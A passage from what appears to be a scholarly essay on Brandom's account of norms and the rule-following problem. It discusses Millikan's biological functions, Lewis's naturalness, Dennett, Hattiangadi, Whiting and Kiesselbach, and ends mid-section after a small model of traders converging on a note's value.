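- We, who describe the community, might supply the missing standard. An anthropologist uses her own standards to interpret distant strangers, and Donald Davidson's principle of charity recommends something similar. But John and Emma belong to a thought experiment about what a community must be like for concepts to arise in it. If their practice has norms only because we attribute norms to it in words, then explicit attribution comes before implicit practice, which reverses Brandom's order of explanation.
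- Brandom might take norms as given and explain only meaning. Hattiangadi grants that this fits most of the book. It does not fit his claim to meet the requirements that he draws from Wittgenstein, or his repeated explanations of statuses by attitudes and of attitudes by sanctions.

The argument is strong against anyone who accepts both that sanctions are dispositions and that dispositions cannot determine norms. A defender of Brandom will deny the first claim, as Salis does. Hattiangadi recommends giving up the second. She thinks Brandom's starting point is plausible, and that his theory of meaning would have a good foundation if a dispositional theory could meet Wittgenstein's requirements. Her paper therefore shows that Brandom's own standards rule out the first horn, but it leaves open whether some natural fact could single out one of the patterns that the dispositions fit.

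### Biological function

The philosopher Ruth Millikan looks for that fact in evolutionary history. Her main example in *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox* (1990) is the male hoverfly. When he sees a female passing, he has to fly to where she is going to be. He sets off at an angle from the direction of the target equal to 180 degrees minus one tenth of the speed at which her image crosses his retina, in degrees per second. If the image moves at 300 degrees per second, he sets off at 180 − 30 = 150 degrees.

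Millikan calls this the proximal rule because it refers only to what happens at the fly's own eye. The distal rule is to catch the female. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare pair this with her example of a rat, whose distal rule is to avoid poison and whose proximal rule is never again to eat what it ate before falling ill. Following the proximal rule usually satisfies the distal one, but a gust of wind can carry the hoverfly off course.

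A version of the pupil's problem also arises for hoverflies. Suppose that no male has ever encountered an image moving at between 500 and 510 degrees per second. Then everything hoverflies have done also fits the rule "turn by the formula, except at speeds between 500 and 510, when you should stay where you are". Millikan answers that only the ordinary rule explains why hoverflies exist today. Males who turned by the formula caught females and had offspring, who inherited the mechanism. The exception played no part in this history, so conforming to it is not among the mechanism's functions. A function here is something a mechanism's predecessors did that explains why the mechanism has survived. This definition contains no normative terms, yet it allows for error. A male whose damaged eye disposes him to turn the wrong way fails to do what his visual system is for, and every male could fail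 to do so in the same year.

Millikan argues in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984) that a mechanism can have the function of producing new things to fit new circumstances. A chameleon's skin, for example, has the function of matching whatever the chameleon sits on, so there is a colour it is supposed to turn even on a surface that no chameleon has touched before. On this view, human learning produces new purposes in the same way, so a pupil can acquire the purpose of adding 2 even though nobody's ancestors survived by continuing the series "+2" past 1000.

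The distal rule also matters for the theory of truth. If understanding a sentence were only a disposition to respond to evidence, its rule could mention only evidence. According to the Diversity Reading List's summary of the paper, Millikan's solution lets a speaker grasp rules that tie sentences to how things are. The male hoverfly shows how this is possible, because his rule concerns females even though he sees only a moving speck.

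Jerry Fodor raised the best-known objection, using a frog that snaps at flies. Where frogs evolved, nearly every small dark moving thing was a fly. Snapping at flies kept the frogs alive, but so did snapping at small dark moving things, and natural selection could not favor one over the other because both descriptions covered the same events. Millikan can answer that the frogs survived because what they swallowed was food, not because it was small and dark. This answer works less well for finer distinctions. Both "catch females" and "catch fertile females" fit the hoverfly's history, and the second arguably explains the offspring better. Appealing to functions excludes the rule with the exception at 500 degrees, which is a real gain, but it is doubtful that functions could distinguish everything people can mean.

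Critics also question whether a function yields a norm at all. A heart that stops pumping blood has failed at its function, but it has not broken a rule. Similarly, a history of selection seems to be the wrong kind of fact to oblige the pupil to write 1002. This objection has force only if meaning involves an obligation of that kind.

### Naturalness

In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), Lewis proposed a different way to exclude odd patterns. He argued that some properties are more *natural* than others. Things that share a natural property resemble one another, as green things do in colour, while things that share an unnatural one, such as grue, may have nothing interesting in common. For Lewis, a property's naturalness is a fact about the world and does not depend on which words we have.

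Lewis then made naturalness part of what determines content. Many interpretations fit a person's behaviour, and those that assign her more natural contents are more eligible. The pupil means whatever best balances fit and naturalness. "Add 2" is more natural than its rival, so that is what he means, other things being equal. A theorist can treat the hut the same way and say that the villagers' norm is the most natural of the 1,024.

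On Lewis's view, the naturalness of a pattern helps to determine what the pupil means, and what he means determines which numbers are correct, so naturalness bears only indirectly on what he ought to write. The proposal also allows for mistakes. If a pupil gets three sums in a thousand wrong, the hypothesis that he is adding and slipped three times fits his output less closely than a rule that includes the three odd results, but the gain in naturalness may outweigh the loss of fit.

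A critic can point out that a definition's complexity depends on which words we take as basic. If we started with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen", we would have to define "green" with a clause about dates. Lewis therefore measures a property's naturalness by how directly we can define it from perfectly natural properties, which he thinks we find through physics, rather than by the length of its definition in just any language. Someone who does not believe that any properties are perfectly natural will reject the proposal at this point.

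People also often follow unnatural rules. A tax may take 2 coins for each field up to the thousandth and 4 for each one after that, and a clerk who has never met an owner with more than 1000 fields may still be following this rule correctly. Lewis can reply that the clerk is disposed to charge 4, and that this evidence outweighs naturalness. But the pupil in Wittgenstein's example is disposed to write 1004, and we say that he is wrong. So fit with dispositions must outweigh naturalness in some cases but not others, and Lewis needs to explain how to weigh them. He could point to differences in what the clerk and the pupil were taught and what they would say if questioned. It seems to be an open question whether those differences are enough without appealing to which interpretation is *correct*.

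### Dennett's evolutionary challenge

In "The Evolution of 'Why?'", an essay on *Making It Explicit* in the collection *Reading Brandom* (2010), Daniel Dennett pressed Brandom on where norms come from. Brandom begins with a community whose members already hold one another to account. Dennett asks how such communities arose, and thinks only evolution can explain this. In his view, there were reasons for what organisms did long before any organism could give or ask for reasons. There is a reason why a cuckoo chick pushes the other eggs out of the nest, although the chick does not know it. The human practice of asking "why?" grew out of a world that already contained reasons of this kind.

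Punishment needs explaining because it puts the punisher at risk. A villager who beats a trespasser may be hit back, while those who stay at home enjoy the same protection without the danger. Selection should therefore favour staying at home. In *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups* (1992), Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson showed how punishment can survive anyway. In their model, it becomes stable if people also punish those who fail to punish. Once such punishment is common, it can maintain almost any behaviour, whether or not the behaviour benefits anyone. This supports Haugeland's claim that norms need not be beneficial. It also means that explaining why villagers punish does not identify the norm they are enforcing.

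Brandom can reply that he is asking what a community must do to count as having norms, not how its ancestors came to do it. As Hattiangadi notes, he does not mean his story about creatures without language as a hypothesis about human evolution. This reply is fair, but it is available only to someone who can say, without mentioning history, what having norms consists in. On a theory like Millikan's, history makes one description of the practice right and another wrong, so the question of what norms are and the question of how they arose have the same answer.

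Some biological errors are easier to explain than others. *From Typo to Thinko* (Dennett and McKay, 2006) distinguishes two kinds of mistake. A typo is a copying error, which a proofreader can find by comparing letters, even in a language she cannot read. A thinko is a mistake in the thought itself, and finding it requires some understanding. Cells correct typos when they copy DNA. The pupil's 1004 is a thinko, because he made no copying error, and an evolutionary account of norms has to explain mistakes like his.

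### Norms from coordination

Trafford, who finds Brandom's account circular, offers one that does not need a community to pass judgement. He takes interaction between two or more people as basic. When people talk, he argues, they often begin a sentence without a settled intention and rely on the other person to complete it. They adjust to each other's words, gestures and sounds, mostly without noticing, and their practical attitudes shape one another through constant feedback. Norms, he writes, "are just the regularities produced by adjustment and correcting mechanisms of feedback".

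An experiment by Simon Garrod and Anthony Anderson (1987), whose work Trafford cites, suggests how this happens. Pairs of players in separate rooms had to describe their positions in a maze to each other. They could do this in many ways, such as counting along rows and columns or tracing a path. The players in a pair tended to settle on the same way, mainly by following each other's last description. Explicit agreements about how to talk played a small part.

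On Trafford's account, people use words like "wrong" and "should" when this process breaks down. One player says "no, count from the bottom", the other adjusts, and the remark becomes part of the feedback that shapes their later talk. As practices converge, people need such remarks less often. Trafford also thinks his account is less conservative than Brandom's, because the person who corrects someone is taking part in the exchange and can be corrected in turn. Any interaction can therefore alter the norms that govern it, and whose corrections count does not depend on fixed membership in a community. Trafford draws in part on Hill and Rubin, whose *The Genealogy of Normativity* (2001) discusses Dennett's and Millikan's biological theories of content alongside Brandom's account.

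The account avoids the circle that Trafford finds in Brandom, because feedback can operate between creatures that share no norms. It also gives failure a natural meaning, since two players who count from different ends do not arrive at the same square. But the gerrymandering problem applies to it almost unchanged. If a pair has played only on mazes with up to seven rows, their success fits the norm "count from the bottom" and also the norm "count from the bottom in mazes of up to seven rows, and otherwise from the top". Players can also coordinate through a shared error, because if both miscount in the same way, they will meet at the same square. Trafford adds that people recognise the resulting patterns as appropriate or inappropriate. If this recognition is just another disposition to respond, it does not determine which norm the players follow, and if it is more than that, it needs the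 explanation that Brandom's attitudes needed.

### Correctness without an "ought"

Every theory discussed so far has tried to derive norms from natural facts. Other philosophers think this is unnecessary for meaning, because meaning does not involve norms. Hattiangadi came to defend this view in *Oughts and Thoughts* (2007), and Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss defended a similar view about the contents of thoughts in *Against Content Normativity* (2009).

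Both sides accept the following claim:

- If a speaker means green by "green", then for every thing x, it is correct for her to apply the word to x if and only if x is green.

They disagree about whether an obligation follows:

- If a speaker means green by "green", then for every thing x, she ought to apply the word to x if and only if x is green.

Hattiangadi objects that the second claim requires the impossible, since there are more green things than anyone could mention in a lifetime, and nobody is obliged to do what she cannot do. A weaker version is only that the speaker ought *not* to apply the word to things that are not green. But suppose that a murderer asks which door his victim went through, and a witness who knows it was the red one says "the green one". She has said something false but done what she ought to do. According to Hattiangadi, the meaning of "green" determines only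 which uses are true, and any duty to use words truly comes from morality or from the speaker's wish to communicate. Glüer and Wikforss similarly say that correctness conditions sort uses into two classes, and that this does not by itself oblige anyone to do anything.

Glüer and Wikforss also argue that rules could not give a thought its content. To be guided by a rule, a thinker needs some attitude towards it, such as an intention to follow it. That attitude also has content, which would have to come from a further rule, and so on. If the rule does not guide her, calling it a rule adds nothing to a description of what she does.

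Daniel Whiting replied in *The Normativity of Meaning Defended* (2007) and *Is Meaning Fraught with Ought?* (2009). He avoids the impossible demand by stating the norm as a permission, so that a speaker may apply "green" to a thing if and only if it is green. Speakers don't have to apply the word to every lawn, but they may not apply it to a red tomato. As for the witness, Whiting says that one obligation can outweigh another without abolishing it. If I break a promise to meet a friend because I have to take a child to hospital, the promise still bound me. Likewise, the witness has an excellent reason to violate the norm for "green", but still violates it.

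Whiting's reply shows that the normative view is consistent, but not that it is true. In the case of the promise, the apology I owe my friend is independent evidence of the obligation. It is hard to find anything comparable that the witness owes the murderer or anyone else. A defender of the view can say that the witness has at least misused the word. But opponents take "misused" here to mean only "used falsely", which implies no obligation that would need to be outweighed.

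Such doubts also apply to Brandom's own vocabulary. Laurier (2009), in *Making "Reasons" Explicit*, argues that commitment and entitlement cannot be analogous to obligation and permission, as Brandom says they are, and that it is doubtful whether commitment is a normative concept at all. One difference is that in a consistent system of rules, whatever is obligatory is also permitted, whereas in Brandom's theory, someone who makes a claim without any reason for it is committed to the claim but not entitled to it.

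If meaning involves correctness conditions but no "ought", the first step of the dilemma is false, because a speaker can mean something without being bound or permitted by a norm. The step would remain true on Whiting's version, because a permission is a normative status. Without the first step, a theory of meaning need not derive obligations from dispositions. It no longer faces the objection that functions and natural properties cannot *oblige* anyone, or the charge that it presupposes norms. The other half of the first horn remains, because the gerrymandering problem arises for "true" as it does for "correct". A theorist who describes people's attitudes as attributing the word *truly* also uses a semantic notion he was supposed to explain. The change does not help Brandom, because he accepts the first step and because the norm for entering the hut concerns what people may and may not do.

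## Brandom's reply that norms are explained from inside normative practice

Brandom accepts the second horn. He describes attitudes in normative terms, does not try to translate those terms into others, and holds that the description still explains something. His account should therefore be judged by how much it can explain using words such as "correct" and "entitled", and not rejected merely because it uses them.

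### Norms that people impose

Brandom's claim that norms are in the eye of the beholder (p. 47) means that norms exist only because people assess performances, though it can sound like a reduction of norms to psychology. He separates it from the claim that physics would describe everything real if it gave the state of every particle, which he rejects. Anyone who accepts both claims has to find a physical description of assessing. As Marchettoni reconstructs the resulting view, communities with the same attitudes must have the same statuses, but it does not follow that statuses depend on natural facts alone. The beholders also take part in what they assess, so Maroldi, in *Making Normativity Explicit*, states the thesis as one about the attitudes of rational beings engaged in social practices of inference.

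Brandom's model is Samuel Pufendorf, a seventeenth-century German jurist who thought that intelligent beings *impose* moral qualities on physical things that are already complete without them. For example, when neighbours treat a stone at the edge of a field as the boundary, they give it a status, and it becomes wrong to plough past it. Weighing and measuring the stone will not reveal this status. Pufendorf thinks people imposed it, but he does not claim that we could describe what they did in purely physical terms.

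Brandom (2015), in *A Spirit of Trust*, his study of Hegel, contrasts Thomas Hobbes's account of obligation with Pufendorf's. Hobbes wanted a more natural basis for obligation, and derived God's right to command from his irresistible power to punish disobedience. On this view, being someone's superior is a plain fact about power, and only its consequences are normative. Pufendorf objected that strength alone cannot oblige anyone. The person who commands must also have done the other some special service or have the other's consent. A sailor owes obedience to a captain he signed on with, but not to pirates who seized him. His consent obliges him only if he gave it freely and knew what he was signing. Pufendorf thus explains the captain's authority by consent, which must itself meet a standard, and Brandom wants to defend explanations of this kind.

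Kant adds a reason for giving attitudes such a role (pp. 50–52). A falling stone obeys the law of gravity whatever anyone thinks of it. On Brandom's reading of Kant, a rule of conduct binds a rational being only because that being acknowledges it as binding, and this separates obligation from compulsion. But if the pupil's acknowledgement also settled what the rule required, he could never break it. So the pupil may decide whether to take on the order "add 2", but not what it requires after 1000. For Brandom, that is settled by a practice that includes other people, so he needs an account of how people hold one another to rules.

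### Penalties that change what someone may do

Brandom varies his example of the hut to show that people can enforce norms without beatings (p. 43). Suppose that when a woman enters without a leaf, the villagers bar her from the weekly festival instead of beating her. She loses a permission, and if she goes anyway, she breaks another norm, which the villagers may enforce by withdrawing another permission. Brandom calls this sort of sanction *internal* and a beating *external*. A community might enforce some norms with internal sanctions only, and an interpreter who explained each normative status by the attitudes that enforce it would then always arrive at another status. Brandom also thinks that a beating is less free of norms than it looks (p. 42), because to call it a punishment is to say that it harms someone, and "harm" has a normative sense too.

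Marchettoni thinks neither point prevents a translation into dispositions. Drivers in traffic show disapproval by sounding their horns, and an observer can list the manoeuvres that make each driver sound the horn without deciding whether the noise is bad for anyone. Penalties that change only a person's duties take longer to describe. In his example, someone who neglects a task from one set gets a task from a second set, then one from a third, and finally an external punishment. Her neighbours are disposed to behave towards her in certain ways, and also to change that behaviour when she fails. Marchettoni identifies normative attitudes with these *second-order dispositions*.

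The translation probably succeeds as a record of behaviour, since an observer can report that the woman finds the festival gate shut. But Marchettoni also concludes that, because second-order dispositions vary from person to person, no objective norms remain for people to share, and that the puzzle about following rules fades because the rules have disappeared. Brandom could cite this conclusion in support of his claim that a description without normative terms leaves the norms out. He and Marchettoni disagree about whether there were any norms to leave out, and describing the behaviour in more detail will not settle that.

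### One assertion and two scores

The norms of assertion matter most for a theory of meaning. Wu (2022), in *Robert Brandom on Semantics and the Objectivity of Conceptual Norms*, recounts that Brandom starts by contrasting a trained parrot with a person. The parrot may say "It is red" whenever it sees something red, much as iron rusts whenever it gets wet. A person who says the same words commits herself to the claim that the thing is coloured, and others may ask for her reasons. Simonelli (2020), in *The Normative/Agentive Correspondence*, sums up the theory by describing assertion as a move in "the game of giving and asking for reasons".

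Speakers keep score in this game through their attitudes. To *attribute* a commitment is to treat someone as bound by it, and to *acknowledge* one is to treat oneself as bound. A person can also *undertake* a commitment without acknowledging it. In eighteenth-century England, a man enlisted by accepting the queen's shilling from a recruiting officer. Officers slipped the coin to drunken men in taverns, who learned they were soldiers only after they sobered up. Such a man had undertaken a commitment because accepting the coin entitled the authorities to hold him to it and to punish him if he stayed away. Brandom treats attributing as the basic attitude and uses it to explain undertaking. On his account, to undertake a commitment is to make it appropriate for others to attribute it.

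A conversation about a mushroom shows how the scores work. Ruth, who has picked mushrooms for years, looks into Omar's basket and says, "That's a chanterelle." Both of them accept that chanterelles are safe to eat when cooked, and that they grow in soil and never on wood. Omar remembers taking this mushroom off a dead stump, which Ruth does not know. Right after she speaks, the scores are as follows:

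| Claim | Ruth's score for herself | Omar's score for Ruth | Omar's score for himself |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is a chanterelle | committed, entitled | committed, entitled | committed to denying it |
| It is safe to eat when cooked | committed, entitled | committed, entitled | not committed |
| It grew in soil | committed, entitled | committed, entitled | committed to denying it |
| A mushroom from a dead stump is a chanterelle | committed to denying it | committed, not entitled | committed to denying it |

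Ruth acknowledges the first claim by asserting it and the next two by being ready to infer them. Omar attributes all three to her. He also treats her as entitled to them, because she usually recognises chanterelles by sight and has no reason to think this case is different. But he does not take her to *know* that it is a chanterelle. For Brandom, to take someone to know something is to attribute the commitment to her, attribute entitlement to it, and undertake the same commitment oneself, and Omar does not undertake it.

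In the bottom row, the two scores for Ruth conflict. Omar reaches his entry by combining her words with his own premise that the mushroom came from a stump. He might report that Ruth claims, *of* a mushroom from a dead stump, that it is a chanterelle, though Ruth would never put it that way. Marchettoni describes a listener in Omar's position as keeping two registers on a speaker. One records what her assertion means from her own perspective, and the other records what it means objectively, although "objectively" here still means from the listener's perspective.

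Omar now says, "I took it off a dead stump." Ruth believes him and inherits entitlement to this claim from him. She is then committed to three conflicting claims: the mushroom is a chanterelle, chanterelles never grow on wood, and this one grew on a stump. Two claims are incompatible, in Brandom's sense, when commitment to one rules out entitlement to the other. Until Ruth gives something up, she is no longer entitled to call the mushroom a chanterelle. She can withdraw her assertion, question Omar's memory, or look for an exception to what they both believed about wood. If she just repeats herself, Omar may stop accepting her word about mushrooms. This is an internal sanction, since her assertions would no longer entitle him to anything.

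This description uses normative terms at every step. Laurier doubts that "committed" is normative, and if he is right, some of what Omar records about Ruth is not a normative status. But "entitled" would still be normative, and Brandom uses it to define incompatibility.

### Why the actual scores are not enough

Suppose Omar's phone rings while Ruth is speaking, so he never works out that her claim commits her to the mushroom's having grown in soil. Ruth does not think of it either. She is still committed to it, because it follows from things she accepts. If her commitments were only those that people actually attributed to her, she would not have this one. Brandom therefore says that her statuses depend on how people *ought* to keep her score. He makes this point in the passage about proprieties (p. 626) that Rosen used to raise his objection.

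Brandom does not appeal to the community's verdict. He complains that theorists who do so tend to treat the community as a person (p. 38). A community assesses things only in the sense that its members do, and they rarely agree about everything. If the experts are to decide, the theorist has to say who they are, and an expert is someone with a certain authority, which is a normative status. In Brandom's theory, no actual score is official, whether it is Ruth's, Omar's or the majority's. Any of them can be wrong, and showing that one is wrong is another move in the game.

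### What Brandom takes from Dennett

Ruth and Omar are already speakers, but Brandom also has to say when it is right to describe creatures as keeping score at all. In "From Intentional Interpretation to Original Intentionality" (pp. 55–62), he starts from Dennett's intentional stance. Someone playing chess against a computer can often predict its next move without knowing anything about its program, by asking what it ought to do given the position and the aim of winning, and expecting it to do that. This "ought" is normative because she is measuring the machine against a standard of rational play. Brandom also adopts Dennett's idea that an intentional system is anything it is appropriate to treat as one, which makes status depend on attitude, as it does in Brandom's own theory.

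According to Brandom, Dennett leaves the person who takes the stance unexplained. She has thoughts about the machine and applies the standard of good play to it. If the machine's states have content only because she assigns it to them, the machine's intentionality is *derived*, and hers still needs explaining. If another interpreter assigned content to her thoughts, that interpreter's intentionality would need explaining too.

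Brandom's remedy is to have the theorist interpret a whole community, whose members she takes to attribute commitments to one another. If she is right about Ruth and Omar, Omar's attributions give Ruth's words their significance, and Ruth's attributions do the same for his. Their intentionality still depends on someone's attitudes, but the attitudes are those of other members. In this sense the community has *original* intentionality, which does not come from an outsider. On this view, a single creature could not give its own moves their significance. It might approve or disapprove of them, but the danger that Kant's idea raised would return, because nobody else could tell it that a move which seemed right was wrong.

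An obvious complaint is that the community has intentionality only *according to the theorist*. But a historian may write that shells were worth something on an island because the islanders accepted them in payment, and her description does not give the shells their value. In the same way, a theorist can describe villagers as giving one another's words their significance without giving the words any significance herself. This comparison answers the complaint as long as the theorist's description is correct. The historian can support hers with records of what changed hands. Brandom's theorist attributes norms, and the villagers' behaviour fits indefinitely many of those, so it cannot by itself show that she has attributed the right ones.

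### How the outside interpreter becomes one of us

Near the end of *Making It Explicit* (pp. 641–650), Brandom argues that the theorist was never really outside normative practice. An anthropologist might study a community whose members keep score only in practice, by relying on one another's reports and penalising bad ones. At first, she can say things about them that they cannot say themselves. Later they acquire words like "if", "not", "she claims that" and "she is committed to", which let them state what they could previously only do. Through this expressive bootstrapping, they become able to say about one another whatever she says about them.

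The anthropologist is also less detached than she seemed. Omar relied on a premise of his own about the stump to work out what Ruth was committed to, and the anthropologist likewise has to rely on what she herself takes to be true about leaves, fires and harvests. In attributing commitments against the background of her own, she is keeping score on the members of the community, who could keep score on her too. For Brandom, interpreting strangers as speakers means counting them among *us*, the people who hold one another to reasons.

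This changes how Brandom can respond to the gerrymandering problem. Twenty beatings fit 1,024 norms if we compare the norms only with the beatings. But the anthropologist has her own norms for what counts as going on in the same way, and by those norms, demanding leaves until the harvest and forbidding them afterwards is a change of practice. Hattiangadi objected that Brandom cannot rely on an interpreter's standards, because explicit attribution would then come before implicit practice. He can answer that he never set out to derive normative practice from anything else, and that an interpreter's standards are implicit in her own practice before she states them.

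This answer faces a problem if a second anthropologist interprets the villagers differently. Suppose her own people regard requiring leaves before the harvest and requiring leaves after it as requiring different things, and she interprets the villagers as following the norm that reverses. Each anthropologist's reading is correct by her own standards. They can argue, since each can keep score on the other, but they may never agree. Brandom could say that one of them is right by a standard that neither of them supplied, but he would then have to explain what instituted that standard. If he says instead that the villagers' norm differs with the interpreter, their intentionality depends on an outsider after all. He would probably refuse to choose, on the ground that answering would require a view of norms from outside every normative practice, but this refusal would not show which anthropologist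 is right. John McDowell defends a refusal of this kind, and as Marchettoni notes, Brandom quotes him at length in support of the claim that normative vocabulary is irreducible.

### Mutual recognition

In 1706 Leibniz made a charge very like Rosen's against Pufendorf's theory that obligations come from the commands of a superior. He pointed out that, if power is not enough, the superior must also be *entitled* to command. Anyone who says that a command created this entitlement too is reasoning in a circle "than which none was ever more manifest". Brandom quotes this remark and accepts that the theory cannot explain a superior's right to command. An opponent may want to put the same argument to Brandom, with "attitude" in place of "command".

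Hegel's answer, as Brandom presents it, removes the superior. People become normative subjects, able to bind themselves and hold others responsible, by recognising one another as such, and the same practice creates their community. In Hegel's story of the master and the slave, the master makes the slave obey but does not recognise him as having any authority. The master gains nothing from the slave's acknowledgement, because he himself regards the slave as having no standing to give it.

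Brandom often uses the example of a chess player who wants to count as good. She chooses whose opinion matters. If she chooses the beginners at her club, she will easily get the status, and if she chooses grandmasters, she probably will not. Either way, the people she has chosen now decide whether she is good. The example shows how someone can be bound by a norm that exists only through people's attitudes, since she helps to institute the status but cannot award it to herself.

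*A Spirit of Trust* clarifies the authority to attribute commitments, which the earlier book left vague. The recruiting officer can attribute a commitment to the drunken man whatever the man thinks of officers, but in the later account this authority is itself a status that the people being judged help to grant. This lets Brandom address the question of whose attitudes count, which Trafford raised with the example of the visitor to the classroom. The account also changes the relation between statuses and attitudes. On Brandom's reading of Hegel, traditional societies treated statuses as independent of anyone's attitudes and as the standard for judging them, whereas modern thought made statuses depend on attitudes. Hegel looked for a third form of normativity, which Brandom describes as one where each depends on the other, so that attitudes institute statuses and are still judged by them.

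Critics will reply that Brandom has described the circularity without removing it. Eve and Finn, who admitted only each other to the club, recognise one another as fully as anyone could, but their recognition does not settle whether they are members, so something else is needed.

A 2011 essay by Brandom suggests what it might be. In the passage that Marchettoni quotes, a hungry creature treats a fruit as food by eating it. The creature is right if the fruit satisfies its hunger and mistaken if it doesn't. A second creature recognises the first as an authority on food by becoming disposed to eat that kind of fruit when hungry. Hunger has the same role as Ada, who founded the club, because a fruit can feed a creature that no other creature recognises.

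But Brandom calls this recognition a "second-order disposition", and Marchettoni takes such passages as a sign that Brandom had become more willing to explain norms by dispositions. If so, he again faces the first horn of the dilemma. The fruits that have satisfied the two creatures belong to many kinds at once, such as ripe fruits, red fruits, and fruits eaten before the next frost. The creatures' dispositions do not settle which of these kinds one has relied on the other to identify. Brandom can base recognition on hunger or keep the account normative throughout, but it is hard to see how he could do both.

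### What Brandom can still explain

Accepting the second horn leaves much of *Making It Explicit* intact. Given norms of commitment and entitlement, Brandom can explain what it is to assert something, have a reason for it, know it, and claim it *of* a particular thing. These explanations are not empty, because they could be wrong. Someone who thinks a claim gets its meaning from what it represents will reject his order of explanation.

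Brandom can also rule out the first row in the table of four assignments, which makes both 1002 and 1004 correct, because "1002 comes next" and "1004 comes next" are incompatible and nobody can be entitled to both at once. But he has to take that incompatibility as a norm of the practice. The rows on which only 1002 or only 1004 is correct also both remain, so scorekeeping relates one answer to another without determining which the pupil should have given.

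Brandom gives up an explanation that would satisfy someone who does not yet see how anything could be correct or incorrect. Such a person would learn that the pupil's teacher ought to strike out 1004 and that others ought to approve of her doing so, but would still want to know why. Brandom thinks no one can give an explanation that would satisfy this person. If he is right, his failure to give one is not a defect peculiar to his theory, but he also cannot consistently present phenomenalism as that explanation.

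The loss affects phenomenalism more than it affects the theory of meaning. A Platonist holds that 1004 would be wrong even if nobody had ever learned arithmetic. She can still agree that 1004 is wrong if and only if it would be proper to take it to be wrong, because she thinks its being wrong makes that attitude proper. To disagree with her, Brandom has to add that proprieties are implicit in what people do. Without this addition, nothing distinguishes his view that norms are human creations from her view.

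But spelling out "implicit in what people do" brings back the dilemma, because Brandom has to say either that dispositions fix the proprieties or that people, *properly* interpreted, are following them. The same choice lies behind doubts about whether a community could be wrong as a whole. Jürgen Habermas expressed such doubts, and Brandom calls them understandable in *Facts, Norms, and Normative Facts*. Wu argues that the objectivity Brandom secures is weak and does not fit with his phenomenalism. Kiesselbach accepts that there is a circle and places it in the practice itself. Lauer thinks *Making It Explicit* can be read in a way that escapes the charges of reduction and circularity, but only if the reader corrects Brandom's general account of what he is doing in the book.

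## The reply that the circle lies in the practice and not in the explanation

Brandom has to say what makes a norm implicit in what people do. Kiesselbach (2012), in *Constructing Commitment*, answers on his behalf. He describes practical attitudes without normative terms, but also calls some of them appropriate. He admits that this involves a circle, but he thinks the circle connects the attitudes of people who deal with one another, and that a theorist can describe it without reasoning in a circle. An engineer can explain how a thermostat and the temperature of a room affect each other without assuming what she set out to explain. Whether norms can be explained in a similar way depends on two premises.

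### The two premises

Kiesselbach finds both premises in *Making It Explicit*, although he thinks Brandom left them partly implicit.

1. People's practical attitudes act on one another in converging feedback loops.
2. A normative claim exhibits the practical attitude of whoever makes it, and so enters the loops too. This includes a theorist's claims about which attitudes are appropriate.

The first premise comes from Brandom's stories about sanctions. Once people respond to one another with symbols as well as blows, each response can provoke another. For example, a teacher crosses out 1004, a colleague shakes his head at the mark, and the teacher frowns at the colleague. Kiesselbach expects such exchanges to settle into fairly stable patterns, and thinks creatures with limited minds and knowledge need them to.

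Kiesselbach builds the second premise from two of Brandom's ideas. One is that people attribute content from within a practice, and confirm or criticise what others say as they do so. The other, which comes from Dennett, is that an interpreter helps to make something an intentional system by taking a stance towards it. Kiesselbach reasons that if a stance is a practical attitude, the interpreter belongs to the system she is studying. He calls this a small step, but it seems larger if the interpreter keeps her opinions to herself, since an attitude that nobody notices cannot influence anyone.

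Brandom suggests that his account of norms is complete only with the eighth chapter of his book, which explains how speakers take up one another's references. When Omar says "it grew on a stump", "it" refers to the mushroom that Ruth called a chanterelle, even though they believe different things about it. Omar can therefore distinguish what Ruth thinks about the mushroom from what is true of it. Kiesselbach thinks this is not enough, because it applies only to talk about particular objects and leaves open whether Omar is right about what Ruth has committed herself to.

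### Paper money

According to Kiesselbach, a dollar note has value because people widely value it, which means that they are disposed to exchange it for goods or other notes. One person's disposition is not enough, because she can only buy something if someone else will sell it. But when enough people have the disposition, the note is valuable, and this makes it appropriate for each of them to value it. In *From Practical Attitude to Normative Status*, Kiesselbach adds that anyone who then stopped valuing the note would be making a mistake, even if nobody noticed. In this example, valuing is the practical attitude and value is the normative status. A critic may object that pieces of paper cannot have normative statuses. Kiesselbach replies that very honest people could do without paper and keep score in their heads of how much each of them "has".

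Sanctions play no part in this. Someone who will not pay more than $1,000 for a new Rolls-Royce is wrong about its value, but nobody needs to punish him, because he has already missed the chance to resell it for many times that price. One trader's mistakes are usually good for other traders. Kiesselbach therefore thinks rule-following more plausibly began with the danger of loss than with sanctions.

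This danger makes money an easier case than meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a norm *instrumental* if it tells people how to reach a goal they happen to have, for example that someone who wants to make a hut habitable ought to heat it. A trader who gives three loaves for a note worth two seems to break such a norm, because he wants bread and ends up with less of it. If he wanted to get rid of his bread, it would be hard to say what he had done wrong. But Kiesselbach (2020), in *On being bound to linguistic norms*, says that reasons to use words in certain ways are not reasons of prudence or morality. The money example shows that shared attitudes can make some acts mistakes, but the pupil who writes 1004 may be making a different kind of mistake.

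Kiesselbach uses the same example for his second premise. Suppose a theorist observing a market claims that a note is worth one loaf, while everyone else exchanges it for two. People will rush to buy her notes for a loaf each. She cannot turn them away by saying that her claim was purely descriptive, because if she is sincere and rational, she should be happy to sell. The note may then come to be worth about one loaf if the market is small, but in a large market she becomes poor and eventually drops out. Kiesselbach concludes that her claim made her own valuing explicit, just as another trader's would.

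### Three traders and a theorist

A small illustrative model, which is not Kiesselbach's, makes the reply easier to test. Three traders value a note at 1, 2 and 3 loaves. In every round, each trader moves her valuation, v, halfway to the group's mean, m, so her next valuation is (v + m)/2.

| Round | First trader | Second trader | Third trader | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
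| 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 2 | 2.25 | 2 |
| 3 | 1.875 | 2 | 2.125 | 2 |

The first and third traders halve their distance from 2 in every round, so the group settles at 2. The traders' valuations depend on one another, but the system still has a definite result.

A theorist who sincerely values the note at 1 now joins the market, and she trades and adjusts like everyone else. The four traders settle at 1.75, the mean of 1, 1, 2 and 3. Her trading reduces the error in her claim that the note was worth one loaf from a whole loaf to three quarters of a loaf. If she refused to adjust, the other three would eventually come down to 1, as in Kiesselbach's small market. If she adjusted in a market with ninety-nine other traders whose valuations averaged 2, she would lower the settling point only to 1.99.

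### What fixes the settling point

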